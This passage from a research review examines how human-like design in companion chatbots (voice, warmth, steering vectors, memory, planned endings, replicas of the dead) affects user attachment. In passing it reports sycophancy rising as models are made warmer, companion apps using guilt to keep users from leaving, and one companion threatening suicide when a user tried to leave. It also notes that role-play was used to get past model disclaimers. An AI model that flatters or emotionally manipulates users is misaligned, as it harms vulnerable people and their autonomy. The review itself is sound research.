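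Emotional use was also concentrated in a small minority of the about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. Most rarely or never showed a given cue of emotional use, but for a few it appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across 981 paid volunteers could easily miss harm to people like these. In a separate survey, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when ChatGPT's voice or personality changed, so adding a buzz to a familiar voice might upset the most attached users first.

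To find out whether a robotic voice limits attachment, researchers would have to keep the chatbot's words, timing and personality the same and change only its sound. They would also need to recruit people who already use companion chatbots, follow them for months, and count any change in the time they spend talking to the chatbots as part of the effect.

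## Manner of speaking: warmth, feelings and claims of a life

A chatbot without a face or voice can still tell users that it missed them. Developers can change this manner of speaking without new artwork or recordings. It is also the only kind of imitation that researchers have tested at several strengths over a month to measure its effect on attachment.

### What makes text seem human

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 types of expression in 395 chatbot replies that someone had described as human-like or harmful. Some replies imply experiences that no machine has had, as when Google's Bard described trying better incense and Meta AI mentioned an air conditioner "that I never ended up using". Others express emotion or presume a relationship, such as Replika's "You can't ignore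 me forever!" The taxonomy also includes much less dramatic language, such as "maybe" and "try", which can make a chatbot seem human by suggesting that it knows it might fail.

DeVrio and colleagues point out that these hedges can also discourage people from relying on a wrong answer. A cap that removed every human-like expression would remove the hedges too.

Developers can instead forbid particular claims. In 2022 Glaese and colleagues proposed that a dialogue system should not claim to be human or to have a body, relationships, opinions or emotions. Commercial chatbots already follow such rules to some extent. When Karami and colleagues asked OpenAI's models directly about their inner states, the models often added disclaimers that they lacked human feelings, so the researchers also used indirect questions and role-play to get around the disclaimers.

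Rules like these may do little to make a chatbot seem less human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions barred it from pretending to be human or claiming human characteristics. Almost 68% still rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 78% found it empathetic.

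The researchers also asked participants, in their own words, what made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality, a soul or warmth. A developer can slow a chatbot's replies, but could hardly make its conversation flow badly without ruining the product.

However, these answers are limited evidence about attachment. The participants mostly talked about everyday topics such as food, which gave the chatbot little occasion for warmth. They could not comment on claims to have feelings or a past, because the instructions ruled them out.

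### Rewriting, scoring and retraining

The easiest way to change a chatbot's manner is to give it written instructions, which users normally don't see. To find out what such instructions might contain, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies to seem less human. The researchers combined these rewrites with earlier proposals into a list of 28 kinds of edit. One participant changed "My favorite movie is" to "An iconic movie is", and another replaced "I'm ready!" with "Prepared for input."

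Some edits went in opposite directions, with people removing expressions of uncertainty from factual answers but adding them to opinions. Other edits did not achieve their purpose. In one reply, the chatbot said it had been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012, and a participant changed "teenager" to "AI", which still left the chatbot with a life story. The researchers did not test whether the edits made people see the system as less human. They found 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, and only five of those had tested this.

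Developers also need a way to check whether a model's manner has changed. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, devised a score for human-like tone that uses GPT-2, an older language model. It compares how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

score = log [ *P*("He said" or "She said" + text) / *P*("It said" + text) ]

A score of zero means the text is equally probable either way, and a score of 0.08 means it is about 8% more probable from a "he" or "she". "Hello!" scores above zero, whereas computer code would score below it.

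In chatbot replies, this score correlated strongly (0.87) with a similar score for social closeness, which compares phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Some of the correlation may come from the method, because the same model calculates both scores from similar phrases. The correlation also does not establish that readers feel closer to the chatbot.

People seem to want slightly less of this tone, at least when they are looking for information. In five datasets where people had chosen between replies, the replies they preferred scored lower for this tone on average. The largest difference was only about 4%, and people showed no clear preference about greetings. Some annotators disliked pleasantries because they added words, and one objected to an AI implying that it was sorry. However, about three-quarters of the participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country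 study said they would prefer an AI more humanlike than the one they had just talked to. People may want a livelier tone in a casual chat about dinner than in an answer to a programming question.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky used their score to retrain a small model, Llama 3 8B. They took 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one, and trained the model to make that reply more probable. This took three hours on one graphics processor. The new model's replies scored lower for human-like tone, and its overall performance on a standard test did not suffer, although it did worse on the part that covers casual chat. Annotators preferred its replies 40% of the time and the original model's 36% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. For a general assistant, then, limiting human-like tone can take little computing and make replies little or no worse for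 users. The researchers did not test a companion chatbot, which people use largely for its friendliness.

### How steering works

Developers can also change a model's manner while it is running. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds another fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at one layer. If *h* is the original activation and *v* is the steering vector, the new activation is:

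*h′* = *h* + *λv*

The strength, *λ*, works like a dial. At zero the model behaves as usual, and a negative value pushes it in the opposite direction.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a steering vector for what they call relationship-seeking, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, increasing self-disclosure and signs of interest in the user. They assembled nearly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights are public.

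In a simulation, steering was much harder for users to undo than written instructions. Midway through a conversation, users asked the model to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. A lonely user could therefore get around a limit that exists only as a written instruction by asking the chatbot to act like a close friend. Steering does not constrain people who control the model, because anyone running an open model can leave the vector out or reverse its sign to make the model warmer.

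The vector changes several cues together, so an experiment that uses it can measure the effect of a generally warmer or colder manner but cannot separate the effect of jokes from that of claimed feelings.

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues first had 297 people rate conversations at different strengths, and confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose, without becoming incoherent. They then recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each, and to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy. They also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which mostly made little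 difference. About 90% of participants completed the trial, far more than in Fang and colleagues' trial of ChatGPT's voices.

The table compares the average result at the two positive strengths with the average at the two negative ones. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warmer minus colder chatbots |
|---|---:|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
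| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more friend than tool | +14.48 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

The trial's main measure of attachment was separation distress, the sadness participants felt at the end of each week's conversations. It rose over the month at every strength, by about 1.9 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, the warmer chatbots lost some of their appeal. Their lead over the colder ones in how engaging they were fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people gradually came to like the colder ones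 more.

Kirk and colleagues also gave a separate group of 1,506 people a single chatbot session and questioned them again about a month later. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship. The effect therefore seems to require repeated contact, so a one-off test of a chatbot could easily miss it.

Participants' emotional and social health changed very little. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into a score for each. The difference between warmer and colder chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Warmer chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

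These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect on health within four weeks. The trial is good evidence that a warmer manner increases attachment, but it found no sign that the extra attachment hurt the average participant. It also did not find the lasting comfort that defenders of companion chatbots would hope for. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

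An average can hide harm to a minority, so Kirk and colleagues looked for people whose sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month while their liking for the chatbot fell. They found this pattern in 23.0% of participants and regard it as a sign of developing dependency. They estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 who used a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one. Comparing warmer chatbots that discussed emotional topics with colder ones that discussed politics, they estimated one more person for every 11.

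"Dependency" is a strong word for this. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so a tiny change counted as much as a large one. Ratings of the warmer chatbots also started high and drifted down, while ratings of the colder ones drifted up. More users of the warmer chatbots would probably have met the definition even if sadness had increased equally in both groups.

### Where a cap would fall on the curve

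Attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5, as did engagement, the tendency to see the chatbot as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship. At 1.0, people liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this decline to the uncanny valley. It also fits the CompanionSim finding that readers thought a chatbot less human when it claimed a relationship with the user.

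A cap could therefore make matters worse. Reducing a chatbot's strength from 1.0 to 0.5 would probably make its users more attached, because it would remove the excess that had been putting them off. A rule against only the most effusive companions might have the same result.

Kirk and colleagues scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to find out where ordinary products stand. The median model from 2025 matched a strength of 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39). That is below the strength at which people grow most attached, so cutting it to zero or lower should reduce attachment. To be useful, a ceiling has to be lower than the product's current level. A ceiling of 0.5 would not affect this model and would let its developer raise the strength to the point where attachment peaks. The developer would have a commercial reason to do so, since engagement peaks there too.

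Models were also becoming more relationship-seeking, by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. In the researchers' tests, one unit of steering strength corresponded to about 2.4 points on a similar scale, so the trend was roughly 0.4 units a year. If it had continued, the median model would have reached a steering strength of 0.5 about half a year later. This is a rough extrapolation, and companies may have changed course, but it suggests that a cap based on the products of 2025 could soon have required a real reduction in relationship-seeking.

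A moderate cut would probably have a small effect. The total difference in sadness between the warmer and colder chatbots was six points out of 100, so going from 0.28 to zero might reduce sadness by a couple of points. The position of the peak is also uncertain, because the trial tested no strengths between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.0, and the estimate for current products relies on another AI model's scores for single replies. The peak is an average for the general public. People who seek out a companion app may enjoy a higher strength, and for them a cut from 1.0 to 0.5 might work as its advocates intend.

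Making a chatbot as cold as possible has a drawback. At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye in their own unpaid time, which 44% did. The rate was highest with moderately warm chatbots, but it was also raised at the coldest setting, −1.0. At that setting, 15.8% felt worse about the AI after saying goodbye, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings, apparently because some people had wanted a farewell and the chatbot brushed them off.

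A strength between 0 and −0.5 looks like a better target. People did not react badly to saying goodbye at either setting, and the colder chatbots were on average about as helpful as the warmer ones.

Written instructions are weaker than steering and may not make a chatbot cold enough to affect how attached people become to it. That could be why the chatbot's formal manner in Fang and colleagues' trial did not protect people.

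### The same design in six countries

All of Kirk and colleagues' participants lived in the UK, and people elsewhere may respond differently. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They separately varied how human-like and how sociable a GPT-4o chatbot was. The more human-like design had a name, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times, while the plainer one had a robot emoji and replied in a neutral, consistent way. The more sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic and asked follow-up questions, while the less sociable one was factual and kept to the task.

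People rated the chatbot with both features 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the chatbot with neither. Each feature alone raised the rating by about half as much. People also engaged somewhat more with the version that had both, by 0.25 standard deviations. That version wrote more, which may have encouraged users to do the same.

Overall, trust did not change. In a game where participants could entrust up to 100 points to the AI, the most and least human-like versions received almost identical amounts. But results differed between countries. In Brazil, the more human-like versions increased engagement, self-reported trust and the tendency to see the AI as a friend. In Japan, the human-like design without the sociable manner reduced self-reported trust, and people were less inclined to see the AI as a friend or use it again.

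These national results are exploratory, and some may be due to chance, because only about 100 people per country tried each version. They also come from one short conversation about everyday matters, so they are not evidence about attachment over a month. Still, they are a reason to test a cap on human-likeness in each country where it would apply, because the same reduction might make an AI less attractive to Brazilians and more attractive to Japanese users.

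The UK trial and the six-country experiment both used text systems that did not imitate a specific person. A natural voice might strengthen the effect of a warm manner, or make claims of a human life harder to dismiss. The peak at 0.5 may not apply to replicas either. A bereaved person may want a copy of a parent to claim to remember a childhood holiday, even though the same claim would be absurd from a general assistant.

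### Whether warmth costs accuracy

Developers might have a reason to limit warmth even if attachment were harmless. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then tested the models on general knowledge, medical questions, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

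Training for warmth raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. To check whether any retraining would raise error rates, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Written instructions to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

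Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the training data rather than warmth. They retrained three models on versions of 15,870 conversations from the same public source, including one with warm replies and one with the original replies. Training on the original replies often did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. One model's score on a test of common falsehoods fell from 74% to 65% with either version. When they used training examples that resembled the test questions, most of the losses disappeared, even with warm replies.

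This is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the first result. But a mismatch between training data and test questions does not explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more errors than cold ones trained on the same conversations. Shi and colleagues also found that all three models scored lower on a test of honesty under pressure after uniformly warm training than after training in which the tone varied with the task (27% against 42%, 22% against 51%, and 55% against 62%).

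Making a model warmer may affect how often it corrects its user more than it affects what it can answer. As Kirk and colleagues raised their vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's score for sycophancy, or agreeing with users regardless of the facts, rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Most other abilities changed little within the range they used in the trial. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly reports that more sycophantic personas were less accurate under conversational pressure but had about the same general knowledge. An increase in sycophancy could do real harm in a companion chatbot, whose users may be sad and mistaken at the same time.

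Shi and colleagues recommend matching a model's tone to the task. They trained models to be direct about mathematics, professional about medicine, firm with users who press a false claim, and warm only in emotional support. In one model, this training raised the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion from 3.7% to 9.6%, so the model still agreed with users more than nine times in ten. Matching tone to task would also do little to limit attachment, because it keeps the warmth in emotional conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who had emotional conversations with the chatbot came to rely on it considerably more than people who discussed politics.

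## Memory, personalisation and the absence of an ending

Besides choosing a chatbot's face, voice and manner, a developer has to decide how much it remembers about each user and for how long. Two companion chatbots that look and sound the same on the first evening could be very different after a year if one keeps a record of everything its user says and the other starts afresh every night.

### What adapts, and the matching limits

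Talking to a language model does not normally change the model. Most memory systems add notes about the user to the text the model processes before it replies. Limiting memory therefore mostly means limiting which notes the software may keep and when it may use them.

The simplest notes are facts about the user. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, collected them with a long questionnaire and used a model to turn the answers into phrases such as "likes mental challenges". Other systems pick out facts as people talk. A developer could limit these notes by subject, so that the software records tasks, such as learning Spanish, but not confidences, such as a user's fear of her father. The two will often be hard to separate, since a person who wants help with a wedding speech may explain a family quarrel while asking for it.

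Software can also bring back earlier conversations, whole or in summary. For their UK trial of warmer and colder chatbots, Kirk and colleagues had a second model summarise each day's conversation and then each week's. The summaries covered the user's circumstances, preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given, and anything it had said about itself. The strictest limit would be no recall between sessions. But a session can continue for as long as the user keeps the chat window open, so the rule also needs a time limit, which a New York State Senate bill on minors sets at twelve hours. A longer limit, such as a month, would imitate ordinary forgetting. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) worry that "persistent exact memory" creates an imbalance between a companion that remembers every detail and a person who forgets some.

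A companion can become more like its user by picking up their slang, jokes and opinions. It can do this from notes about the user, or the developer can retrain the model on the user's preferences. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred retrained models to models that only had notes, which gives developers a reason to retrain. To limit this imitation, a developer could give the companion a fixed character, with the same manner and views for every user. The developer would also have to keep that character fixed through product updates, since some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

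Users also shape a companion by correcting it and rating its replies. A developer could let the software keep corrections of fact, such as a sister's name, and ignore signs of which replies the user liked most. A stricter rule would stop users from resetting a companion to an earlier state. Knox and colleagues suspect that people who can erase a quarrel this way will not learn to repair one.

### Why being remembered might make an AI hard to replace

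Like an old friend, an AI companion that remembers a year of confidences doesn't need everything explained. This gives it an advantage over a rival product, and perhaps over a new acquaintance. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. They argue that memory gives the relationship a shared past, so a forgotten detail can feel like damage to the relationship rather than a technical fault. Some products make this memory visible. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes how companions on Nika AI write a journal entry about a conversation, including their supposed feelings, once it passes fifty exchanges.

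Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) argues that memory deepens dependence because it lets a system "get you" without an explanation. Its source is a news story about the views of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, not a study of users. *Not Forgotten* (2026) provides a little experimental support. In that study, 43 people met a humanoid robot head both with and without a memory of them. Memory increased trust and warmth, but it did not make the robot seem significantly more alive. Of the 43 people, 27 preferred the version with memory, a majority too small to rule out chance.

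It also matters whether the AI is hard to replace with another AI or with a friend. Memory could tie someone to one company's product without taking them away from friends, who remember things too. Memory is also not always what users value. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analysed about 800 forum posts about companions that had changed or ended. Some users exported their chat logs and tried to rebuild the companion on another service, as though the record were the companion. But one user wrote that a newer model would have all the old one's memories and still not be the same being.

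Part of the user's investment is learning how to use the system. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a two-week trial of a support agent in which people's opening accounts of their troubles became about 3.4% shorter each day. By the end the accounts were more than a third shorter, yet people rated the agent slightly more helpful than at the start. They had apparently learned how to talk to it, and a cap on the agent's memory would not erase what they had learned.

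### The memory arm of the UK trial

Kirk and colleagues assigned memory at random, separately from the chatbot's warmth, so their trial is a much better test of memory than forum posts. For 999 participants, the chatbot received the summaries and an instruction to use them. For another 997, it treated every conversation as the first. Users clearly noticed the difference. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, the memory group averaged 83.6 on a 100-point scale and the other group 33.0.

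Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, on their emotional or social health, or on most signs of attachment. It did move people 2.98 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and raised their ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 4.53 points. A warmer manner shifted the first rating almost five times as far and the second more than twice as far.

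People may feel known by a chatbot largely because of its manner. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. A warm reply to what someone has just said can apparently make them feel known. If so, a developer who wiped a warm companion's memory every night would leave much of that feeling intact.

### Whether the trials were long enough

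The daily chats in the UK trial were short and totalled little more than three hours over the month, so participants and chatbots built up little shared history. Half the participants debated policy, and a chatbot that remembered their views on taxation was unlikely to feel like a confidant. The averages combine these participants with those who discussed their health and relationships, and combine warm chatbots with cold ones. Memory might matter mainly when people discuss private matters with a warm chatbot, as they do with the companions that companies sell.

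Akbulut and colleagues' experiment involved longer and more personal conversations, though over only five days. They asked 992 people to seek advice about their relationships from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions, another's had the questionnaire results, and a third's had neither. Closeness to the chatbot grew in all three groups, by 0.15 points a session in the group without personalisation. Memory added 0.03 points a session, which was not significant. The 95% range was about −0.03 to 0.09, so memory could have made closeness grow 50% faster without the experiment detecting it.

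Memory may have led people to disclose more. The number of personal disclosures in users' messages rose by about 0.25 a session with memory and 0.16 without personalisation, although people whose chatbot had memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate. The result was exploratory, and the difference in the overall averages fell just short of statistical significance. If it holds up, people tell more to a chatbot that remembers what they told it before, which gives it more to remember. That would be a good privacy reason to limit the storage of what people confide, even if closeness stayed the same.

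After the five days, people in the memory group and in the group without personalisation reported feeling less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not report this drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot seems plainly machine-like when it draws on a questionnaire but resembles a person when it recalls yesterday's conversation. But this does not explain why comfort also fell among people whose chatbot recalled nothing. The result therefore gives no reason to think memory caused the drop, though a questionnaire does look like a promising way to personalise.

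*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest relevant study from 2026, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It did not vary memory, but its data allow an indirect test of whether confiding in a companion keeps people using it. If so, the users who had disclosed the most at the start should have been the most likely to still be using it. Instead, the most likely were those who had used it intensively. The test is weak because users can tell a companion a great deal that its software never keeps, and because most of the original sample did not return.

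Psychiatric Times calls for research on relationships that last "years, not weeks". The evidence so far that memory adds little to attachment covers only the first few hours of conversation.

### Companions that never leave

Human relationships end through death, distance, quarrels or changing priorities. A companion program does not age or move away, and Knox and colleagues treat this absence of a natural endpoint as a potentially harmful trait in its own right. They attribute it to the fact that software lasts and to the commercial incentive to keep subscribers. Products also change so quickly that designers rarely see the late stages of a relationship. Users may contribute too, since someone can want the companion tonight but not want to depend on it in five years.

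Knox and colleagues argue that the user therefore has to end the relationship alone and may feel guilty about it. They quote a Replika user who was so troubled by how the AI could "go on without me" that they had stopped talking to it for a day. The paper predicts that such feelings will leave people with less autonomy, money and time with others, but describes its causal claims as speculative. It also concedes that human endings cause great suffering and may be no less harmful than a companion that stays. Its case depends instead on comparing today's companions with better-designed ones whose relationships with users can end well, and it doesn't test that comparison.

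Many current products make leaving harder than it needs to be. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, which kept people engaged for longer. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, one of the 16 young adults studied had a companion that threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Developers can remove this behaviour without deciding whether companions should have a lifespan, and users seem unlikely to lose anything as a result.

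### Session limits, withdrawal and planned endings

Session limits are the simplest stopping point. Character.AI capped use by under-18s at two hours a day while it phased out their access to open-ended chat. A daily limit protects sleep and homework, but a relationship could still continue for decades.

Knox and colleagues propose gradual withdrawal, in which a companion becomes more independent over time or comes to prefer long periods of downtime. They also suggest that a companion's story could end. They cite the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized virtual pet of the 1990s, as a precedent. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset the children who owned them, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left.

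Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew up a more detailed version. Their companion is a cloud, chosen because people expect clouds to form and disperse. When a user makes progress with other people, for example by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the connection. The companion tells the user that the skills they have practised "leave with you, not with me". The design is an illustration, not a tested product. The researchers found no major platform that had planned its companions' endings.

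The forum posts offer some support for letting users decide. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed better able to move on than those whose companion a company had altered or withdrawn, but they may have been more ready to leave. People who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One repeatedly loaded archived conversations into a new copy and waited for it to "glitch, and die again". This suggests that an ending should be clear and final, which conflicts with Namvarpour and colleagues' recommendation that users be able to take their data elsewhere, because an exported archive makes such attempts possible.

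The UK trial had a planned ending, and few of those who said goodbye felt worse for it, except at the coldest setting. People who had used the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of wanting to say goodbye as a separate group who had talked to it only once, so the wish was probably more than politeness. But ending a few hours of paid conversation is much easier than ending a relationship of several years.

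Some of these designs would also break other caps. A companion designed to "prefer" solitude or want a dignified end, as Knox and colleagues imagine, imitates an inner life more closely than one that is simply available. It might also give users a new reason to feel guilty, and Knox and colleagues themselves advise against expressions of vulnerability that make people protective. Plainly telling users the closing date at the start would avoid both problems.

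### What forgetting costs

Therapists and tutors keep notes for good reason. A person with a chronic illness would have to explain it again every day to a chatbot that forgot everything overnight. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, participants wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations, whether or not their version could use data from a wearable device. One hoped it could use past conversations to find patterns in their stress.

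Forgetting could also be dangerous. A chatbot with no record of earlier sessions cannot detect that someone has mentioned suicide three nights in a row. It cannot withdraw gradually either, because it cannot determine how long the relationship has lasted.

The trials give this objection less support than one might expect. Memory did not make the chatbot more helpful in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and it did not significantly raise ratings of usefulness in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment. So forgetting seems to do little harm in short conversations about everyday problems. Neither trial involved medical care or a long project, where a record matters far more. Records can also be wrong. In *MEM-STRESS*, the wearable device logged runs as swimming, and the chatbot told one participant that a good night's sleep had been a bad one.

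A reasonable compromise would be to keep practical and medical facts in a file that the user can read, correct and delete, and to let other personal disclosures expire. A separate safety system could count warning signs without passing the details to the companion. Namvarpour and colleagues also favour giving users control of memory, but the most attached users are the most likely to turn every kind of recall back on. Even a mandatory limit on memory would be easy to evade, since anyone can save a conversation and paste it into the next one.

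## Replicas of a particular person, living or dead

A bereaved son can use his mother's text messages to build a chatbot that imitates her, much as some users save a companion chatbot's old conversations to rebuild it on another service. Such a replica is the most literal kind of substitution, because the user can name the person it stands in for. A designer can limit a replica by making its face or voice less lifelike, or by restricting what it says in that person's name.

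### How a replica is built

Developers usually start with a general-purpose language model, which writes fluently but has little information about the person. *Verification of the factors of individuality through avatar’s speech generation system* describes a replica that adds a store of facts about the person, instructions describing their personality and speech patterns, and a synthetic version of their voice. When someone asks a question, software finds relevant facts in the store and passes them to the model, which writes an answer for the synthetic voice to read aloud. To find out what makes a replica recognisable, the researchers compared it with a version without any personal information and with the person's own answers. Listeners heard all three in the same synthetic voice.

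A developer can also fine-tune the model by training it further on the person's own writing. Adding a face has become fairly easy. Liu and colleagues made their realistic doubles from iPhone recordings, and each took about three hours of work.

A replica's answers are guesses, however much material it is built from. In Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones*, the Cambridge researcher Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska explains that the software links pieces of information and extrapolates the person's most likely answer. Julia Stoyanovich, quoted in NYU's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine*, says that combining data from several sources is so arbitrary that repeating the process a day later might produce an entirely different result. She also recommends separate versions for different users, so that private information doesn't leak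 between them. A man's messages to his wife may be unsuitable for a replica that his children will use.

### Playback, third person and first person

The most restricted design only repeats what the person said or wrote. For the USC Shoah Foundation's *Dimensions in Testimony*, Holocaust survivors answered hundreds of questions on camera. Visitors ask a question aloud, and software picks the recorded answer that fits best. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes a text equivalent, "Fredbot", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil built to preserve the memory of his father, Fred. It answers descendants' questions only with exact quotations from Fred's letters and other papers. HereAfter, a commercial service, records customers' stories in interviews, and relatives can later ask its chatbot for them.

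Playing back recordings limits what a replica can say but not how realistic it is. A filmed survivor has a real face and voice, which no synthetic avatar can improve on, but the system can't invent a memory or give an opinion on last week's news. It can still mislead by choosing a badly matched answer or taking a remark out of context, and it can't answer a grandchild's question if nobody thought to ask it during the recording. This hardly matters for some purposes, such as comforting people with dementia, for whom carers already play recordings of relatives.

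An AI designed to speak in the third person can say new things, but only about the person. It might tell a user that Jenny's favourite flower was the tulip, whereas a first-person replica of Jenny would write "I love tulips." Morris and Brubaker call the third-person design "representation" and the first-person design "reincarnation". The two also differ in whether the AI uses the past tense, has the dead person's name, and may claim to be alive or to have a soul.

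First-person replicas have attracted the most attention. After her friend Roman died in an accident, the engineer Eugenia Kuyda trained a neural network on his text messages and released the chatbot to the public. His friends and family had mixed reactions. Project December lets paying customers "simulate the dead" by text. The magazine Dazed describes a viral advertisement for the app 2wai in which a grandson talks to a replica of his dead grandmother from his first words until he has a child of his own. Séance AI, by contrast, intends its replicas for short-term use, to give mourners a sense of closure, according to Popular Science's *Do ‘griefbots’ help mourners deal with loss?*

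### Design choices for "generative ghosts"

Morris and Brubaker call an AI that represents a dead person and can produce new content a "generative ghost". It might also act on the person's behalf, for example by earning money for their heirs. Morris and Brubaker identify seven choices its designer must make.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Who creates or authorises it | The person copied, or someone else |
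| When it starts | Before the person's death, or afterwards |
| How it speaks | As the person, or about them |
| How many there are | One, or several for different audiences |
| Whether it changes | Fixed at a certain date, or able to develop |
| Whether it has a body | A chatbot, or a robot or immersive avatar |
| What it represents | A human being, or an animal such as a pet |

Design choices for a replica of a dead person matter most when they interact. A replica of a dead child could stay the same age forever or grow up alongside the child's surviving classmates, and it is hard to say which would be crueller to the parents. Morris and Brubaker think mourners may be more likely to believe that a replica really is the person if it speaks as that person, develops over time or has a body. They do not rule out any of these features, because a replica that speaks as Abraham Lincoln is probably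 less risky than one that speaks as a user's dead husband.

They also suggest that a ghost could monitor its users for signs of overuse and respond by referring them to a professional, shortening its hours or "reducing its own fidelity". With the last response, the ghost would imitate the person less closely as a user's dependence grew. Nobody seems to have tested the idea. It might work for someone who has drifted into a habit, but Morris and Brubaker also warn of "second deaths", in which a mourner grieves again because a ghost has ceased to exist. A daughter whose father's voice becomes more mechanical each time she calls might feel that she is watching him decline again.

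### Safeguards that leave the likeness alone

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) bases its safeguards on three roles: the person whose data goes into the replica, the person who holds the data after the death, and the person who talks to the replica. One mourner may fill both of the last two roles, but the interests attached to those roles can conflict.

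Three invented products illustrate the problems. In one story, a woman makes a replica of her grandmother that copies her grandmother's accent and even her typing errors. She enjoys it until her free trial ends and the replica, now funded by advertising, advises her to order carbonara from a delivery company instead of using her grandmother's recipe. In another, a dying father secretly pays for a replica of himself to run for twenty years. His son ignores it and gets a stream of messages, while his daughter finds the daily conversations draining and can't have it switched off. In the third, an eight-year-old's replica of his dead mother begins to describe meeting him in person.

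Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that providers:

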